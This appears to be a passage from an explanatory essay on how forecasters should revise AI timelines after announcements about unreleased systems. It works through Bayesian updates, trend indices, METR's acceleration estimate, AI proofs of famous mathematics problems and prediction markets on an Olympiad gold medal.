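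Two other factors probably contributed. Claude combined several lines of published research, including a paper from 2000, so it may have succeeded partly because mathematicians had not tried a productive combination. It also failed at its assigned task and succeeded at a related one. Anthropic might have announced progress on any of several related problems, and this selection makes the success weaker evidence of Claude's ability. The disclosure is therefore evidence that Claude has a fairly general ability to find and combine existing ideas, but much weaker evidence that it could reliably solve a chosen problem.

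For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI disclosed enough to make several competing explanations plausible. It started the work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours were wrong, but they came from real progress on related questions by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had an unusual reason to think such problems were within reach.

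OpenAI's staff also managed the search. They had some groups of agents try to prove the statement and others try to disprove it. When a smaller group of agents solved the Euler problem, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The staff used Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI says its staff based these interventions on the agents' own results and did not supply the mathematics.

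Some of the mathematics came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which had already produced a breakdown in the fluid but needed a force that was not smooth enough. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked with Claude and Codex for most of a year, and had a checked proof of their own Euler result by 22 August. The two teams got this far within weeks of each other, which suggests that the problem had become much easier than its 90-year history implied. OpenAI couldn't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models.

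A forecaster who learns all this should lower the probability that the proof required a large general advance, but the Euler result limits how far. That result took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, whereas Navier–Stokes took at most 880,000 (10,000 agents for 88 hours). The model had therefore solved another famous problem with less than 1% of that maximum, which is harder to explain by brute force.

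It is also unclear whether an older model could have made use of 10,000 agents. Many weak agents might repeat one another's mistakes or lose a good idea among millions of messages. If so, the number of agents is a sign of a more capable model, as in the case where heavy spending raised the probability of the fast world to 86%. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-6 Astra the same number of agents, time and Euler solution, though the test would cost millions of dollars.

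High cost limits who can use an ability now, but perhaps not for long. By March 2026, a model with only 30 billion parameters had solved the same five Olympiad problems as OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The model repeatedly checked and revised its work, much like Huang and Yang's program. The comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress, because the solutions had been public for months and could have influenced the model's training.

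### One success or a capability?

After a striking result, it is most useful to ask whether the system can repeat it on fresh problems that someone else chooses. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the system can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, or that it solved one that happened to suit it and would solve only 5% of the others. A single success on a fresh problem raises the probability of the broader ability from 50% to 91%.

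Researchers used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. So many successes make it very unlikely that AI's mathematical results are just a few lucky matches between problem and system. But the successes came from several models and set-ups, so they are weaker evidence about any single model or set-up.

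A true result is also stronger evidence about a system if people named the problem well in advance. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the August bound obsolete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argued that until then one could reasonably suspect AI of solving just those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion is now much harder to maintain, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades earlier.

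A forecaster should then ask whether the system would have succeeded with someone else in charge. Alpöge is an expert in the field, and says he guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him near the end. The employee behind the zeta result supplied encouragement but no mathematics. If non-experts could regularly get results like Alpöge's, that would be strong evidence that the ability lies mostly in the model. Giving an older model the same budget, tools and instructions would also separate the new model's contribution from the set-up's.

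Even a reliable ability may be narrow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models able to solve the hardest problems in those fields would still struggle to plan a wedding. More theorems would do little to settle this, so a forecaster whose milestone covers other kinds of work needs to see the same system, or one trained the same way, succeed at some of that work.

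## How is the update carried through to a date?

A timeline gives a probability to each possible date, and evidence shifts probability from some dates to others. The running example has only two dates, 2028 in the fast world and 2034 in the slow one, so the mean date is 2034 minus six years times the probability of the fast world. Each percentage point added to that probability makes the mean date about three weeks earlier.

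The lab's announcement that its hidden system did T was 2.9 times as probable in the fast world as in the slow one (0.33 against 0.114). It raised the probability of the fast world from 40% to 66%, which moved the mean date from 2031.6 to about 2030.0. The table gives the same calculation for other things the forecaster might learn. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the forecaster knows | Fast world | Mean date |
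|---|---|---|
| Nothing about T | 40% | 2031.6 |
| The lab announced T and had tried only T | 66% | 2030.0 |
| The lab announced T after trying ten such tasks | 48% | 2031.1 |
| The lab announced T and outsiders confirmed the published output | 75% | 2029.5 |
| The system can certainly do T | 77% | 2029.4 |
| The system can certainly do T, but only with enormous computing power | 59% | 2030.5 |
| The system certainly can't do T | 27% | 2032.4 |

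Even if we were certain that the system can do T, the mean date would be only 2.2 years earlier, because there is a 10% chance that a lab in the slow world would have such a system. If the lab selected T from ten tasks, the shift shrinks by about two thirds.

The median moves much further than the mean. Before the announcement, the slow world had a probability of 60% and the median was 2034. The median then jumps six years to 2028, only because the probability of the fast world crossed 50%. Real forecasts spread the probability over many years, so their medians move more smoothly, but a forecaster should also give the probability for a fixed date. In the example, the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 rises from 40% to 66%.

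### What the next piece of news can change

Suppose that somebody will soon test the system well enough to settle whether it can do T. The forecaster gives 78% to a confirmation, which would raise the probability of the fast world to 77%, and 22% to a refutation, which would lower it to 27%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average back to the present figure:

0.78 × 77% + 0.22 × 27% = 66%

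The two mean dates, 2029.4 and 2032.4, average back to about 2030 in the same way. This follows from the rules of probability, whatever numbers the forecaster starts with:

P(fast) = P(confirmed) × P(fast | confirmed) + P(refuted) × P(fast | refuted)

This result is usually called conservation of expected evidence. Forecasters can expect a test to change their minds, but not in a known direction on average, so anyone who is sure that the next result will make their forecast date earlier should move the date now.

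The two possible changes can still differ in size. A confirmation would bring the mean date forward by only eight months, because the forecaster already expects it, while a refutation would push the date back by 28 months. The refutation is less likely by just enough that the two changes, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

The same rule applies when the lab announces nothing. Before the announcement, the forecaster gave it a probability of 20%. If that figure covers announcements up to the end of the year, and the lab announces nothing by then, the probability of the fast world should fall from 40% to 34%. A forecaster who makes the date earlier after every announcement but never makes it later in quiet periods will end up with dates that are too early, even if each update seems reasonable.

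### Counting one capability three times

A single capability can produce several headlines. In the example, the lab might announce T in March, release the system in June and see outsiders confirm the result in August. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 2.9 each time, as if each event were a new surprise, would put the probability of the fast world at 94% and the mean date at 2028.4.

That would be a year too early. All three events are evidence about the pace of progress only because they are evidence that the system can do T, and T is just five times as probable in the fast world. More confirmations of T can't raise the probability of the fast world above 77%.

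A release or an outside test can add new information, such as the cost of each attempt, the success rate on fresh tasks or the system's performance at other kinds of work. Forecasters should update on this information only to the extent that it differs from what the announcement led them to expect. It helps to write down those expectations on the day of the announcement, because forecasters can otherwise easily update a second time on something they already believed.

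Other people's forecasts can also lead someone to count the same evidence twice. If a well-known forecaster moves to an earlier date because of an announcement, someone who has already updated on that announcement should not update again because the forecaster moved.

### When did the capability arrive?

Every capability of a hidden system has at least three dates: when the lab first had it, when the lab announced it, and when other people could use it. The gaps between these dates varied widely in three prominent cases.

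| System | Inside the lab | Announced | Available to others | Delay after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | By December 2024 | December 2024 | 16 April 2025, in a weaker version | About four months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | OpenAI planned a different, improved version | Several months at least |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, in an early version | 7 April 2026 | Partners on 7 April; its successor Mythos 5 on 9 June | None for partners, nine weeks for the successor |

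The release date for o3 comes from Epoch AI. An OpenAI researcher said that the company would release an improved version of the Olympiad model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. He explained that public releases now need a high level of polish. Of the three models, only Mythos Preview has a known starting date, because Anthropic gave the day it made the first early version available to staff. Outsiders learned about the model six weeks later.

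These dates are for particular models, and the abilities can arrive on different dates. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which seemed to be about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Someone preparing for such attacks would have been wrong to wait for Anthropic to release Mythos. By contrast, the o3 that reached customers after four months lacked some of the ability OpenAI had announced.

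A developer's later models may not catch up with its hidden one. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, three months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, and judged that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026).

### Milestones inside and outside the lab

The same news can move two timelines by different amounts if one is for what a lab can do and the other is for what the public can use. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a timeline of the first kind. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a project to build human-level AI. A company could reach this milestone without selling the system to anyone.

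Suppose the two dates in the running example are for use inside a lab, and the forecaster at first expects a public release six months later. The mean dates are then 2031.6 for internal use and 2032.1 for public use. If the forecaster learns nothing about future releases from the announcement of T, both dates move forward by about a year and a half.

But suppose the lab also says it is withholding the system because it is dangerous, and the forecaster concludes that labs will hold back their strongest systems for 18 months instead of six. The internal date still moves to 2030.0, but the public date moves only to 2031.5. If the forecaster expected a delay of 30 months, the public date would be 2032.5, which is later than before the announcement. Two forecasters who agree about the pace of progress could therefore move their public dates in opposite directions after the same news.

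A forecast of an internal milestone also has to give some probability to dates before the forecast was made, because a lab may already have reached it. In March 2026, few outsiders could have known that Anthropic's staff were using a model with the abilities that the company announced in April.

A hidden system can also bring later milestones forward directly, by helping its developer build the next system. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, and they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If that is right, a forecaster should not divide the remaining time to a milestone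 by four just because staff report working four times as fast.

### A jump, a faster trend or an early look

Many forecasters estimate dates by extending a trend in test scores. When a hidden system scores above the trend, how the estimated date changes depends on why the system scored higher.

A result above the trend could be a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. It could also be the start of a faster trend. Or it could be a point on the old trend, seen early, if the forecaster drew that trend through release dates and the lab showed the model months before it would normally release it.

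The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes it useful for comparing these explanations. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a lab announces a hidden model 6 points above that line, and two milestones lie 42 and 84 points above the line's current level.

| Explanation | Years to the nearer milestone | Years to the farther milestone |
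|---|---|---|
| Early look at the old trend | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| One jump of 6 points | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| A jump, then twice the old rate | 1.3 | 2.8 |

A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same five months. A faster trend saves more time the further away the milestone is.

A forecaster who gives 40% to an early look, 40% to a single jump and 20% to a faster trend would expect to wait 2.5 years for the nearer milestone and 5.2 years for the farther one. The faster trend has the smallest probability but accounts for two thirds of the change in the nearer date and almost four fifths of the change in the farther one. For a distant milestone, finding out whether the slope has changed is therefore worth much more effort than measuring exactly how far the new model is above the line.

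### Mythos Preview against the trend

Anthropic tried to measure such a change with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The calculation estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. It uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Outsiders can repeat the method with public scores but can't reproduce the company's numbers.

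Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. Depending on the breakpoint, the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only record-setting model after that break.

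The result also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview is roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. At the old rate, that gain would take about six months. If we date Mythos Preview to its announcement, the gain took 61 days, which is about three times the old rate. Dating it to its first internal use, on 24 February, gives nearly ten times the old rate, and dating it to the release of Mythos 5, on 9 June, gives only 1.5 times. The internal date is the wrong one to use here, because Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 for some time before its release too. A forecaster should use the same kind of date for both models.

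Anthropic tested the finding by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level precisely, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made Mythos Preview look better or worse. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster rate would continue.

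Extending the faster rate anyway leads to extraordinary forecasts. Progress is often measured by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Suppose horizons had been doubling every three months and the pace tripled to one doubling a month. If Mythos Preview started with a horizon of 87 hours in April, the best models would have reached about 11,000 hours by early November, more than five years of full-time work. The 87 hours is itself extrapolated from the AECI scores, so the calculation uses the same jump twice, for the starting point and for the rate.

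There is reason to think that much of the rise was a single jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also probably a larger kind of model than the Opus series, and moving to a larger size may produce a gain that a company can't repeat every few months. But Opus 4.7 doesn't rule out a faster trend, since it came too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development.

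Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. If Anthropic is right, the rise did not yet come from AI speeding up its own development, though human researchers might still make further advances of the same size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

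Even the size of the jump depends on what one measures. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cybersecurity tests, most of which concern building exploits. *How good is Mythos?*, which used only public data, found the model roughly on trend in cybersecurity, a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks, and about three months ahead on a software engineering test where it might have memorised some answers. A forecaster whose milestone is about general research ability should not simply adopt the seven-month figure.

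### What the unreleased models added

By November 2026 there was more evidence about the slope, some of it from unreleased models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its data included three such models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

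METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought the use of AI in research probably caused most of the current acceleration, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

The hidden models are important for choosing between a jump and a faster trend. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the internal models rule this out. There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

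The jump has already happened, so only the slope affects the remaining time. A milestone that was three years away at the old rate would be 1.6 years away at 1.9 times that rate, and 1.8 years away at 1.63 times. METR's interval gives a range of 1.1 to 2 years. These figures assume the new rate stays constant, which it might not if AI contributes increasingly to the research or if the labs run into a bottleneck.

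An unreleased model may be only slightly ahead of the public ones. dprkay points out that two of the hidden versions have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that lead is about three weeks of progress.

A forecaster deciding how much weight to give METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) should consider that METR had far more access than outside testers usually get, but that the public can't check most of what it saw. METR's staff could study data that no press release would contain. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and the report explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on the missing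 material. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

thezvi argues that people with inside information had long been saying that progress was fast, so outsiders should have expected an investigator with the same information to agree. By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster who had already allowed for a faster rate inside the labs should update only on the difference between that rate and METR's estimate. Multiplying the faster rate by 1.9 would count the acceleration twice.

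### From a score to a milestone

Extending the trend line on an index gives a date for a future score. The forecaster still has to decide which score corresponds to the milestone, and that choice can affect the date more than any single announcement. The December 2025 revision of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from how the revision modelled AI's contribution to research, and less came from new data.

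Most indices also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI measured an acceleration after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but warns that it may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check. In November 2026, Naam compared popular extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The tasks that AI could complete in real work were much shorter than the extrapolations implied. The length of the internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October.

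Naam's comparison doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because it used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. Both could be right if models are improving quickly at well-specified tasks and more slowly at messy ones. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. A forecaster should therefore apply only part of the measured acceleration to a milestone such as "AI can do most office jobs", but could apply nearly all of it to a milestone defined by a score on a coding test.

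Measurement may also become less reliable just as it matters more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In April, Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on its automated research tasks, so these tests could no longer show that a model fell short. The company had to rely more on trends and its staff's judgement.

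### Successes are lower bounds, and silence is not failure

A confirmed success shows that a system could do at least that much by that date. The ability could be older, and the system could be capable of more. For instance, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, outsiders learned that AI had acquired this ability sometime between the last test that every model failed and April 2026. A graph that places the ability in April uses the latest possible date.

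Outside tests can also understate what a system can do. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview had to rediscover five key ideas from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test those four. Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound because the model had too little time to run many experiments. Poor judgement about its own ideas also held the model back, so it might have missed the fifth even with more time. A forecaster should record "at least four of five in the time allowed" and leave open whether the model could find the last one.

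If the year ends without an announcement about T, the probability of the fast world falls to 34% and the mean date moves to 2032.0. A forecaster who recorded this silence as a failure would instead use 27% and 2032.4, the figures for a system that certainly can't do T. That would be too pessimistic, because the lab would have said nothing 40% of the time even if its system could do T.

If the lab is more secretive, its silence is even weaker evidence. If it would announce T with probability 0.1 when its system can do it and 0.01 when it can't, a silent year lowers the probability of the fast world only from 40% to 39%. An announcement would still have a likelihood ratio of 10.

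### How much evidence does a trend rest on?

The public data behind AI timelines have large gaps, and closed systems make them worse. Costa examined a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to see whether it could support a forecast based on training compute. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and METR had not measured a time horizon for any of the open systems. As a result, only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

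Seven points are enough to draw a line but too few to show why scores rise. The line could also be biased because some closed systems have no compute estimates. If those systems used unusually large amounts of compute, leaving them out would make progress look less dependent on compute than it is. If they instead used better methods with ordinary amounts of compute, leaving them out would make progress look more dependent on compute than it is.

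The capability figures have a different weakness, because 52 of the record's 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is only as varied as one drawn equally from about 1.85 sources. If METR's tasks favour certain kinds of system, all 52 results could share that bias. A forecaster should treat them as repeated readings from one instrument, and would learn more from a second programme that measured some of the same systems than from another time horizon result from METR.

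A change of test can look like a change in the rate of progress. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon test with version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If horizons doubled every six months on the old test, the same models' horizons would double about every five months on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without a correction might mistake this for a faster trend.

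The audit can't show that existing forecasts are wrong, or whether their dates are too early or too late. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the compute analysis, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI systems. The large share of METR results makes the record dependent on one programme, but it isn't evidence that METR's measurements are biased. The audit also covers only public evidence. Developers may have much fuller records of their own compute and test scores, and could use them to make better forecasts than outsiders can.

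## How have forecasters revised after announcements about unreleased systems?

Some forecasters publish their dates and probabilities, so outsiders can see how they reacted to news about unreleased systems. The longest record concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had been forecasting an AI gold medal for years before unreleased models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

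### Early forecasts of an Olympiad gold

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) competed in a large tournament on risks to humanity. One question was when AI would win Olympiad gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

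The experts had therefore given the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the other group had. They also did better on three AI benchmarks in the tournament. This seems a good reason to prefer their views on AI, though the four questions all concern one fast-moving field and so are not independent. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so the tournament doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

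In 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also estimated the chance of a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or higher, as quoted on the betting site Manifold.

Christiano also wrote down how he would react if Yudkowsky was right, which forecasters rarely do. He said he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI ability from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so he regarded the medal as fairly modest evidence. He expected to update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

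According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano saw about a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. The 2022 and 2026 questions are different, but the planned update on the Olympiad could explain only a small part of such a change, so most of it must have come from later evidence.

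### The betting markets in 2025

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. Manifold's markets use play money. Stored copies of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* show prices of 51% on 24 May 2025, 44% on 1 July and 38% on 9 July, just before the Olympiad.

The price was falling while OpenAI and Google were preparing the systems that reached gold. Traders argued mostly about models they could use. One pointed to a test on the US Olympiad in which leading models scored below 5%, and another replied that the newer Gemini 2.5 had scored about 25%. A third bought "No" because of what the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview, and suspected that Tao had inside information.

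Inside information might not have helped traders much. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The falling price therefore doesn't show that traders overlooked evidence they could have had. It was reasonable for them to become less confident as the contest approached and no lab showed a model that seemed ready.

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google followed on 21 July, as Willison recorded at the time. Under the market's rules, any AI counted if it met the time limits, had no internet access and had not seen the problems beforehand. The rules set no other limit on computing power and did not require public access, so the announcements were enough for a "Yes".

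### Does a private system count?

Other markets on the same contest had narrower rules. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* counted only models the public could use, or that a public paper had described in detail, before the Olympiad began. Its price was 12% on the day the broader market stood at 38%.

Taken at face value, the gap of 26 percentage points means traders attributed about two thirds of the chance of gold to systems that nobody had yet published. But only nine people had traded in the narrower market, so its price is weak evidence of what traders in general believed.

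That market also led to a dispute. After the Olympiad, researchers (apparently Huang and Yang) got gold-level results from an already published model by adding new scaffolding. One trader, who admitted having a stake in the outcome, argued on Manifold that this shouldn't count because nobody had published the scaffolding before the contest and the researchers had given small hints on two problems. The rule required a published "AI model" but didn't specify whether that included the scaffolding.

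A third market was on whether an AI "publicly accessible" before the contest would win gold. Its creator meant to count a model that outside safety testers had received, but not AlphaProof, which only Google could use. The creator wanted to exclude models trained on the contest's problems, and later wrote on Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* that it might have been better to ask whether the AI had produced its solutions on the days of the exam. A private system could have counted under that wording. The market resolved "No" on 29 July, eight days after Google's announcement.

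The clearest mismatch was on Polymarket, where people bet real money. They traded about $1 million in a market titled "ai wins math olympiad in 2025", according to trading data on Struct. The rules tied the answer to two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Two AI systems had already reached gold-medal scores, but neither competition had recognised a winner, and late trades in "Yes" shares were at 0.1 cents, or a probability of 0.1%.

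The Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the Olympiad. Yudkowsky had already objected in 2022 that this requirement could make the answer "No" even if the technical ability existed. He kept his 16% probability for the ability itself.

| Question | Systems that counted | Price in the stored record |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI wins gold in 2025 | Public or private | 38% shortly before the contest |
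| A published AI model wins gold | Public, or described in a paper beforehand | 12% on the same day |
| "ai wins math olympiad in 2025" | Winners recognised by two outside competitions | 0.1% in late trades |

All three prices could appear under a headline about whether AI would win Olympiad gold. Before using such a price as evidence about hidden systems, a forecaster should check who must be able to use the system, who decides whether it succeeded and by what date the proof must be public.

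Survey questions can also depend on whether a system has been released. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human work, and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves once more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. A lab could therefore have an unreleased system with these capabilities for months without affecting how the question resolves.

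### A milestone that AI had already passed

People can also forecast a distant date for something AI can already do. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The experts typically expected this around 2030 or later, but a model reached that level in early 2025, within months of the survey.

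The model was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had announced an early version in December 2024, when the survey was just beginning, so a system able to pass the threshold may have existed while people were still answering. Secrecy was one obstacle to knowing this, but someone also had to run the test on the new model, and until then even OpenAI might not have known whether it would pass.

The mistake also affected estimates of current risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached the threshold. An expert who held both views should have multiplied their estimate of current risk by five after learning the test result. Without hearing about the result, they would have kept planning for the lower risk.

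Before forecasting when AI will pass a test, it helps to check when someone last gave that test to the strongest model then available. If that was a year ago, the forecaster should assign a substantial probability to AI already being able to pass it.

### Revisions from August 2025 to August 2026

Not everyone expected powerful AI sooner after the Olympiad. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the medals deserved only a small update. Later that month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

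These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 0.82, so the news was stronger evidence against the early date than against the later one. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that by August a model might succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress fell well short of that, although the time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. The faster doubling might have reflected a single jump when o3 came out.

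Greenblatt based the revision on released models and dated each by its public release. Readers on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that OpenAI was holding back its Olympiad model, so GPT-5 could have been well behind the company's internal models. Another reader suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. If so, its modest gains were weaker evidence about the best system OpenAI could build.

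In spring 2026, Greenblatt gave a median of about early 2031 for full automation and a 25% chance by mid-2028. He cited faster progress and more help from AI in research, and he expected the time horizon trend to steepen earlier. He soon added that further thought had moved his dates slightly later.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its AI forecasts about once a quarter. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling faster, with Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time falling from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

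All the models the two forecasters named as reasons for revising were public. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against its arriving by then, so some people expecting it must be slight evidence in favour.

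By August, inside information played a larger role, but the forecast dates hardly moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 times and thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so that difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

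The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months. But the last survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was well above the earlier trend. The forecasters therefore treated the model as if it had arrived when that trend predicted, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth.

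| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Anthropic's surveys, uncorrected | 8 |
| 3.5 months | The same surveys, with Mythos Preview put back on the old trend | 15 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's own estimate | 21 |

Correcting for a single model, which only Anthropic and its partners could use at the time of the survey, almost doubles the wait. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time less unless the exaggeration is growing.

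A reader asked whether OpenAI's unreleased Astra had influenced the August forecast. One of the forecasters said no, because the forecasting model already allowed for stronger systems every few months. By conservation of expected evidence, this is the right response to an announcement about as impressive as expected, but it would be wrong for one far ahead of schedule.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel revised its forecasts more slowly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AGI as defined above. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

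The panel had not given AGI dates under this question before, so the survey doesn't show whether their dates changed. It does show a change on a repeated question about how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

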